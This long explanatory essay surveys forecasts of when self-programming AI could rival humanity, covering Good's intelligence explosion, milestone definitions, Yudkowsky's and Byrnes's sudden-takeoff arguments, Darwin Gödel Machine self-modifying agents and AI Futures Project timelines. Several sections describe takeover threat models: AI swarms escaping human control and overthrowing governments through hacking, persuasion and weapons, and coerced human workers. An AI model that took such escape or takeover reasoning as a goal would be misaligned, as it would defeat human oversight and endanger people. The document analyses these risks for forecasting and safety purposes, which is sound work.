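# When machines could rival humanity: forecasts for self-programming AI, from months to decades

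## What a robotic rival is, and what a forecast date refers to

A robotic rival is a machine, or a population of machines, that could compete with humanity for control or resources. It might have robot bodies, or it might run entirely inside data centres and act through computer networks, money and people it persuades or pays. Forecasts of its arrival range from the next few months to never. Those that expect it soon are mostly based on self-programming AI, meaning AI that writes the code, runs the experiments or trains the models used to create its successors. If machines can do that work, each generation might help to build the next, and other advances could come sooner.

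### Good's argument

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, supplied the reasoning in the 1960s. Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, which would lead to an explosive development in science.

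The version that people quote today dates from 1965 and comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He therefore wrote, in his best-known line, that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make" (reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within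 the twentieth century.

By definition, a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. It doesn't follow that each better designer would improve its successor by enough for the process to continue. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" happen, but people have disputed it ever since. Present-day forecasters have also relaxed his starting condition. The machine need only surpass people at AI research, not at law or poetry, and that might happen a good deal sooner.

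Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* illustrates the idea with AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It played itself millions of times and within days could defeat earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. This is narrower than what Good had in mind, because AlphaGo Zero got better at playing Go but not at designing Go programs, and people had written its learning procedure. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, placed the field somewhere between AlphaGo Zero and Good's idea, with "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Recursive self-improvement is a stronger condition, a loop in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI faster. People disagree about how little human help the loop must involve to count as recursive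 self-improvement.

### What AI researchers do

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, describes AI researchers' work in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The researchers look for optimisations in complex software, design and test experiments on how to train models, and build the interfaces through which people use them. Ball thinks much of this is software engineering.

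The work runs in a cycle. Somebody has an idea, perhaps a change to a model's internal structure that might let it learn more from the same text. The team turns the idea into code, tries it on small models, and decides from the results whether the gain is real and will hold at larger scale. The ideas that pass go into a training run, in which thousands of chips work for weeks or months to produce a new model. Researchers then shape the raw model into a usable assistant, a stage called post-training. Ball cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that such ideas let the same computing power deliver a model about four times better each year.

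Speeding up one part of the cycle does not speed up the rest in proportion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, modelled the process in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model separates coding from "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, and includes computing power for experiments as a further input. Coders who work a hundred times faster still have to wait for chips and still need someone to choose which experiments to run. Research taste is the part of the work that people have kept longest. At the end of 2025, Scientific American reported that humans still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found forecasters still discussing research taste as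 the main limit.

### The milestones

The first milestone, the automated coder, concerns coding alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Human engineers may still do some important things better than an AI that meets this definition. With an automated coder, a company could implement any experiment almost as soon as somebody thought of it, but would still have to work out which experiments to run.

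*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the milestone of a superhuman AI researcher roughly at the point where a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than employ a team of the world's best human ones working without AI. From then on, the whole cycle of AI research could run without people. But the definition covers only AI research. Such a system might be mediocre at legal work, and it would still have to wait for chips.

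Top-expert-dominating AI extends the standard to virtually all mental work. Roughly, it is AI that could automate all white-collar jobs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines it more exactly as AI that could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not be able to do all those jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips to run that many copies, and the jobs need not actually disappear. (Superintelligence is AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.) Without machinery or people to direct, even top-expert-dominating AI could only write the repair manual for a power station, not carry out the repair.

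Takeover-capable AI is AI that could overpower governments if it tried. Whether it would try depends on its goals. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, lectured on the danger in November 2026. According to the summary introducing *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he thinks a swarm of AI models that had escaped human control might try to bring down a government as soon as 2027, and might succeed. He thinks the machines would have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

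Self-sufficient AI could do without humans. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains her concept in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. If a plague killed everyone, self-sufficient AI could maintain its machines, keep the power plants running and continue to grow its population. Robots would mine quartz, refine it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips.

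The first three of these five come roughly in order, but the last two can change places, depending on what a forecaster thinks a takeover needs. If hacking, persuasion and weapons are enough to seize control, takeover comes first, and people keep running the mines under AI control. Lee can imagine an AI that makes all the high-level decisions for a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as it tells them. He thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace those people cost-effectively, although it would take tens of millions of them, and he hopes they would refuse. Cotra guesses that today's AI population also depends on tens of millions of people. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, she points out, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could matter a great deal. Machines that killed everyone before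 they were self-sufficient, however, would end their own supply of chips and power.

Cotra's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence puts takeover at the other end of the sequence. She grades each sector of the economy by what would happen if all humans left it:

- At adequacy, the machines can just barely produce something by themselves. Farming has never got this far: without people, every tractor would stand still.
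- At parity, removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people.
- At supremacy, removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner is now dead weight.

Cotra applies the three grades first to AI research and then to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. She calls a takeover "trivial" only once AI reaches supremacy in production, well past the point where it is barely self-sufficient. This is compatible with Christiano's warning, because he is talking about when a takeover attempt might succeed, not when it would be almost certain to.

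### Reading a date

The definition of a milestone matters more when the milestone seems close. Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. When she wrote the post, for example, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, so she could honestly have given a forecast of two years or five, depending on the milestone. She also thinks that adequacy might pass unnoticed, since no company would hand its research to machines that could barely do it.

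Surveys show the same effect on a larger scale. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. The AI Futures Project, which cites both figures, adds that the answers changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the chance of an event by a given year or for the year at which the chance reached a given level.

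A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, and some of the remaining probability can lie much later. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 40 percentage points before his median span five years, while the 40 after it span more than fifty. Reporting only "2032" would hide both tails. The early tail matters as much for planning: a commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* whose median for the full automation of AI research was early 2031 still gave it a 25% chance by about mid-2028. Medians also change. The AI Futures Project reported that the automated-coder median of Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the turn of the year and April 2026, and the group's forecasts moved sharply earlier again in November.

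Some forecasts are conditional. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues called a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies do slow down, the absence of such a researcher in 2027 will not show that the forecast was wrong. To get an unconditional figure, a reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the milestone has a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, which makes the milestone slightly less likely than not even though the conditional forecast is unchanged.

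Even an exact date for a capability does not settle when anyone outside the laboratory would notice it. Mowshowitz lists other events that people may be forecasting: an impact on the physical world, the moment humans drop out of AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. These could be years apart. He also reports an OpenAI employee's complaint that when people say humanity may be "no longer in control," some mean extinction and others mean a gradual loss of influence.

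The delay between capability and effect can be long. Lee watched Starship's sidewalk delivery robots on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger but its robots were still not everywhere, even though, as far as he could tell, the hardware had needed no great breakthrough. He says Waymo's driverless cars basically work, but it will still take years to build the factories and win the regulatory approvals before most taxis are driverless. The delay may be shorter in software, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. Secrecy can also hide a capability. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an analyst who points out that AI companies have unreleased models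 more powerful than the public ones.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee are forecasting partly different things, though they seem to disagree by forty years about how fast AI will progress. Asked about self-sufficient AI, Cotra says it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance in the first twenty and a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes.

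But Cotra reminds Lee of a Twitter post in which, by her account, he wrote that he would not be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but that it would lack enough bodies. Lee does not dispute this and goes on to explain what is wrong with the bodies. Most of his fifty years therefore seem to be for developing and producing hardware. He allows ten to twenty years just to get from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a human to the hundred million or billion cheap, repairable robots needed. If the question had been about machine cognition, the two might have given similar dates.

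Lee and Cotra still disagree to some extent. "Would not be surprised" is weaker than "more likely than not", and Cotra's ten years already include physical automation, which she expects companies to develop in parallel with the software. Still, anyone who took Lee to mean "AI is fifty years away" would have misread him, and would be badly prepared if machine minds arrived decades before robot bodies.

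The four main views, as they stood in November 2026, differ in their milestones as well as their dates:

| View | Typical date | Milestone | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any moment | The coming months, or already past | Loss of human control, perhaps unnoticed at first | Companies have stronger models than the public sees, and a first crossing could go undetected |
| Within one to three years | 2027 to 2029, without a deliberate slowdown | Superhuman AI researcher, then top-expert-dominating AI | METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic runs at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI |
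| In about a decade | Mid-2030s | Self-sufficient AI, on Cotra's forecast | Physical work becomes automatic alongside mental work, with smarter AI to run the robots |
| In several decades, or never | 2040s to 2110s, or never | Self-sufficient AI, on Lee's forecast; machines able to do every human job | Robots take decades to make cheap, durable and numerous |

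## The view that a rival could appear at any time

Most people who say that a robotic rival could emerge today mean that nobody would see it coming, not that they expect it today. In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that the best forecasters of earlier inventions were probably the ones who said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both decades ahead and the day before. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

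On this view, the world may already have enough computer chips to run a rival, so nobody would need to build anything conspicuous first. Only one idea may be missing, and someone could have it at any time. That person could then write a program that improves itself, much as Good imagined, and it might pass human level before outsiders had heard of it. The evidence for these steps varies greatly in quality.

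### Inventors who thought their own inventions distant

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he supervised one at the University of Chicago.

Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. The date also depends on what the best-informed people know, and almost everyone else knows less. By the last three months before his reactor ran, Fermi knew how to build it, but a physicist outside the project would probably still have called it decades away.

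The two cases show that an expert can be completely wrong about how far off a technology is, even when that expert is about to invent it. They don't show how often this happens, because they were chosen for the inventors' mistakes. Measuring the error rate would require counting every technology that experts called distant, including those that still don't exist. Yudkowsky grants that many people who called flight distant were right when they said it.

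He also doubts that most AI experts have a method behind their long forecasts. At a conference where a panel agreed that AGI was far off, he asked the panellists for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to interpret. Scores were then 50 to 60%, and the panellist said they would not reach 80 or 90%. Within months, a paper reported a score of about 70%.

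The fire alarm in the title is about social pressure. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone acted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected the signs of AGI to resemble the smoke, with experts arguing about each one until the end.

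The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would warn that human-level AI was approaching. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* pointed out that this only works if there is ample time between these achievements and human-level AI, which other experts doubt.

Nine years later, Yudkowsky's prediction has a mixed record. He thought people would hardly dare to say that AGI was ten or fifteen years off until it was very near. In 2026, forecasters publicly gave dates as early as 2027. He might reply that AGI is indeed near, but he may instead have overestimated how embarrassed people would be to make such forecasts. He was right that people would still disagree after the signs appeared. He had listed an AI that seems smart in conversation among the things that would convince sceptical scientists. A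 later commenter on the essay said that ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation and asked whether it was already an AGI.

### One missing idea

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes a detailed case for a sudden arrival in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). ("Foom" is slang for AI that quickly goes from unimpressive to superintelligent.) He thinks that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, and that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is still undiscovered. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a small genome and had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans with that same design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm must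 remain undiscovered.

He guesses that a human-level system could learn everything from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip. Once the new kind of AI first did something impressive, he thinks it would take 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, compared with the millions of person-years he attributes to the scenario *AI 2027*. That would take two years at most, and perhaps only as long as a single training run.

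Byrnes expects such a short gap because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would be more like AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started from nothing and learned by playing itself. Most of the work would come before the system was useful. Once it could reach human understanding, a little more work and training would take it further. Self-improvement might shorten the last stretch, but Byrnes's argument, unlike Good's, doesn't depend on it.

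Byrnes also expects the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of these minds at human speed. Researchers call this surplus a hardware overhang. If chips pile up while software lags, the first program that works can immediately run as an enormous number of copies. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, credits Shulman and Sandberg with the argument that an overhang could make powerful AI arrive abruptly.

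Byrnes expects almost no warning before the new kind of AI appears, but that does not mean he expects it soon. In June 2025 he put it "probably" 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050. He doubted that anyone would get there in under five years, though he did not rule it out.

The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, but not how hard it is to find. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks how much of a new paradigm AI needs, and lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models. Multi-layer neural networks date from 1967, and modern deep learning came 43 years later, in about 2010. The later discoveries are the transformer, which is the network design behind language models (2017), chatbots (2022), and models that reason at length before answering (2024). If the missing idea is about as big as the 2024 one, somebody could have it next month,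 but if it is as deep as neural networks, it might take decades.

Byrnes has since softened his language. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), recorded in February, he said that he should never have predicted a "plateau" for language models, and that he would have underestimated them if forced to guess earlier. He still thinks they cannot keep building new concepts on earlier ones for years, because what they work out during a task stays in temporary text and never enters the trained network. If he is wrong about that, a rival could come from language models, which people are at least watching closely.

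### Programs that rewrite themselves

Self-programming, in the literal sense, means that a program edits its own running code. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, designed the purest version in 2003 and called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine changes its code only once it has found a proof that the change would increase its expected utility, meaning how well it can expect to achieve its goal.

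Such a machine would never knowingly make itself worse, but it would also hardly ever change, because in practice nobody can prove that a change to a complicated AI system will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding program, which might seem clearly useful but could hinder a model trained to work in another way. They therefore built a system that relies on testing instead of proof. It changes its own code, takes a test, and keeps the results for later generations to build on.

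It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The procedure then repeats 80 times:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. High scorers have the best chance, especially if they have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code.
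3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks during the search, but some of that gain was probably luck, so the full-benchmark score is fairer. The agents learned techniques familiar to programmers, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and attempting a problem several times and picking the best answer.

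To test whether the self-improvement mattered or any long search would have done as well, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes and never benefited from them. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The full system's discoveries also carried over to another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the starting program solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. These results are evidence of a loop in which better agents make better changes, at least over 80 rounds.

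The system improved the tools around Claude 3.5 Sonnet but could not change the model itself, and its designers left retraining for future work because of the cost and complexity. It also could not change the rules for choosing parents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and ended level with the best open, human-designed agent but behind the best closed ones, so the experiment did not show a program overtaking human programmers in an afternoon.

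Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Hyperagents, also from 2026, can even edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. Whether such a loop would speed up or run out of improvements depends on how quickly further gains become harder to find.

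### Weaker versions usually come first

The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's sudden-takeoff scenario in a debate that began in 2008. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded copies of human brains, which now looks less likely. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, therefore treats Paul Christiano as the main defender of gradual progress, although Christiano gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

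Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make, so somebody will make it first. A slightly worse superintelligence would already transform economies and armies. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. People call this a "slow" takeoff, but it means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so.

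History mostly supports him. The Wrights flew gliders before they flew an aeroplane, and Fermi's team built smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the one that worked. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where huge profits are possible, though he offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases. Even Yudkowsky's Winograd example fits the gradual view, since a rise from 50 or 60% to 70% is only a good year's progress.

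A reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1* applies the same reasoning to brain-like AI. The commenter argues that the first versions of such AI would be inefficient, so they would run on huge clusters of chips more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers would also combine them with language models to get useful results sooner. The commenter thinks a simple core wouldn't help much, because the core of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide and still took years of research to reach.

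Both sides can cite the commenter's figures for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described earlier. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power, which leaves plenty of room for intermediate versions. But in one training run, the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best in 25 hours. Its progress was continuous, but someone who checked once a week would have missed it.

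Secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose a company improves its internal model a little every month but releases a new one only once a year. Its staff see twelve small improvements while the public sees one large one, or none if the company stops releasing models. AI companies do keep models stronger than the ones they sell. Fermi's reactor ran in 1942, but most people first learned of atomic weapons from news of Hiroshima in 1945. Christiano's argument therefore gives insiders reason to expect a warning, but outsiders will get one only if somebody tells them.

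How well a project can hide depends on how much hardware the first working version needs. Thousands of chips need buildings, electricity and staff that outsiders can notice. If Byrnes is right about the gaming chip, tens of thousands of groups could train a rival, and nobody could watch them all. His estimate is the weakest part of the case for a completely invisible arrival, because it rests on his own views about what the brain computes.

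Growth figures may not be much of a warning either. Christiano once expected an economic boom, with the world economy doubling in four years, to come before a takeover attempt. The economy is nowhere near that pace, so if the attempt he now fears came in 2027, his earliest date, it would come before the boom.

### The chance on any given day

Being unable to rule out a rival appearing this afternoon is very different from expecting one to. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explained the difference with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, however many they have made, so they get no warning before the 1 appears. But the chance of a 1 on each roll is only 5%.

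The same arithmetic applies to days. If a rival were equally likely to appear on every day and the average wait were 15 years, the middle of Byrnes's range, the daily chance would be about 1 in 5,500 and the chance within a year about 6%. With an average wait of two years, the daily chance would still be only about 1 in 730. A high chance for today would require evidence that a rival was close, which the no-warning argument cannot provide.

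Past rolls of a die also don't help predict the next one, but AI research leaves evidence that can inform a forecast. Another commenter on the essay objected that Yudkowsky was not being probabilistic enough, because finding no sign of strong AI in the published literature is weak evidence that no laboratory has it, though not proof. If weaker versions do come first, each one that appears should raise the estimated chance of strong AI, and each year without one should lower it a little.

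Yudkowsky wanted to persuade people to start work on controlling AI before they felt sure, and his argument didn't require a high chance of a rival appearing on any given day. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien ship that would land in thirty years, no sensible person would wait twenty-nine years before thinking about what to do.

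## The view that a rival is likely within one to three years

Forecasters who expect a rival by about 2029 think they have evidence that one is close, most of it from inside the AI companies. They argue that AI systems already do much of the engineering in AI research and are getting better at choosing experiments, which people still do. Once AI chooses experiments as well as the best researchers do, a company can run its whole research effort on as many copies as its chips will hold, and those copies will work on improving themselves. They think this can happen without the idea that Byrnes believes is missing, and without robots, because all the work takes place inside data centres.

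A superhuman AI researcher would not yet be a rival to humanity, but the systems it helps build could be. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), expects that if AI research goes through this feedback loop, the resulting systems will quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

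The small group of people who hold this view disagree about how soon the danger will come. Mother Jones calls the overthrow of a government by May 2027 an outlier among their forecasts. Most of the group think extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project has built a mathematical model of this reasoning that simulates AI progress under many assumptions. In the model, better AI improves coding and the choice of experiments, which speeds up progress and leads to better AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the process into three stages but uses the same formulas throughout.

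**Automating coding.** The model depends on an estimate of how capable AI must become to replace a company's programmers. At first the forecasters based this on METR's time horizons, guessing what length of task an automated coder would have to manage and extending the trend to that length. They then adjusted the trend for shortages of chips, money or electricity, which could slow it down, and for help from AI, which could speed it up. The trend might also steepen by itself, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon.

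**Automating research taste.** A shortage of chips still limits experiments, so faster coding helps less and less, and further gains come mainly from choosing better experiments. The length of this stage depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic and how fast it improves afterward. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human in the field.

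The acceleration begins here, as the AI improves its own research taste. If its taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the one before, even without more chips. Otherwise the acceleration fades until somebody builds more data centres. Some simulations go from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while others stall.

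In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after an automated coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive less than three years after. In August 2026 he and his colleagues made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model to account for the time it takes to train a new AI system with each batch of improvements, which they had ignored before.

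The model's builders don't claim much certainty for it. Only some of its numbers come from data, and the rest are guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in the same December post that he didn't much trust the model's date for the automated coder, and trusted its takeoff speed even less.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

A serious weakness of forecasts based on time horizons is that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So in August 2026, Lifland and colleagues began to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

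They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only the part that AI adds. Suppose that uplift is 2 today and that the added part doubles every five months:

| Months from now | Uplift minus one | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 | 17 |

Kokotajlo's own median estimate of the threshold for an automated coder is an uplift of 20, which the trend reaches after about 21 months, in May 2028. The full model's median threshold is 32, which the forecasters think is a little too high because the model does not allow for AI completing coding tasks less efficiently than people.

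Kokotajlo's starting value is a compromise. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026. The growth rate comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, implying a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

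The forecast is not very sensitive to the starting value. With an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2, the same calculation gives May 2029, only a year later. If employees always exaggerate AI's help to the same degree, the resulting error in the forecast is therefore limited. With an uplift of 2 but a doubling time of ten months, the calculation gives early 2030. The forecast would be much less accurate if employees had begun to exaggerate more, or if the growth were about to slow.

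The forecasters also used revenue. An AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points its models gain on the capabilities index, so they extended that relationship to the revenue they would expect when an automated coder arrives. Time horizons, uplift and revenue gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three. He and his co-authors admit they may have chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

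In August the three forecasters' median dates for an automated coder still lay more than two years apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is earlier than the simple calculation's May 2028 because, in the full model, the doubling time shrinks as coding approaches full automation. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

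### The update of 10 November 2026

The group's forecasts had moved in both directions before then. *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. By the turn of the year Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and his forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. The forecasts then shifted to earlier dates in April and again in August. That August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median for the same milestone was about 2030.

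METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues each forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, with medians ranging from May to November. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

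They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. A company with more productive staff but the same chips would speed up by less than 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given under a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. It also put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

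The forecasters then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | What it assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Progress continues at the recent rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that employees report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep becoming more automated at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
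| Uplift per index point | Each extra point on the capabilities index brings a growing increase in uplift | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | AI can keep accelerating through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures model | Only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration count | February 2027 |

The research-taste, labour-uplift and automation-level methods leave out any further speed-up from AI, so their dates would be too late if the feedback loop is real. Only labour uplift puts the milestone after 2027. The forecasters suspect that this method's assumption of exponential growth is too cautious, although employees may overstate how much AI helps them.

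The filtered model gives the earliest date. In the typical simulation that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of an average human researcher by September 2026. The date is later if the simulations must also match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, because many that fit the November figure had been growing too fast.

Six methods point to roughly the same period, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem because they draw heavily on METR's estimate and on what Anthropic reports about itself. An error in that evidence could shift several of the dates together. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, that is within the range the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected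 for 2026, so most of the surprise would disappear.

When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event seems to happen, the model may be right and the event merely unlikely, or the model or the measurement may be wrong. Filtering works best in the first case, because it keeps the old formulas and discards only the simulations that don't fit. The forecasters looked for mistakes in the model and its settings but reached no firm conclusion, and they called this work highly preliminary. They had published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They said the calculations might contain errors but doubted that any would overturn the main result.

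Little of the evidence behind METR's estimate is public. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying that competitors could use them. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who works at METR, wants far more concrete evidence and better evidence. Outsiders who accept the 2027 forecast therefore have to trust METR's judgement about figures they cannot see.

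### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano came to a similar view without a detailed model. In his lectures in November 2026, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would have no more chance than one person fighting the American military. He saw some risk within six to twelve months but placed much of it later. He warned that no formula or comparable past event could supply a probability, so any figure would be somebody's opinion.

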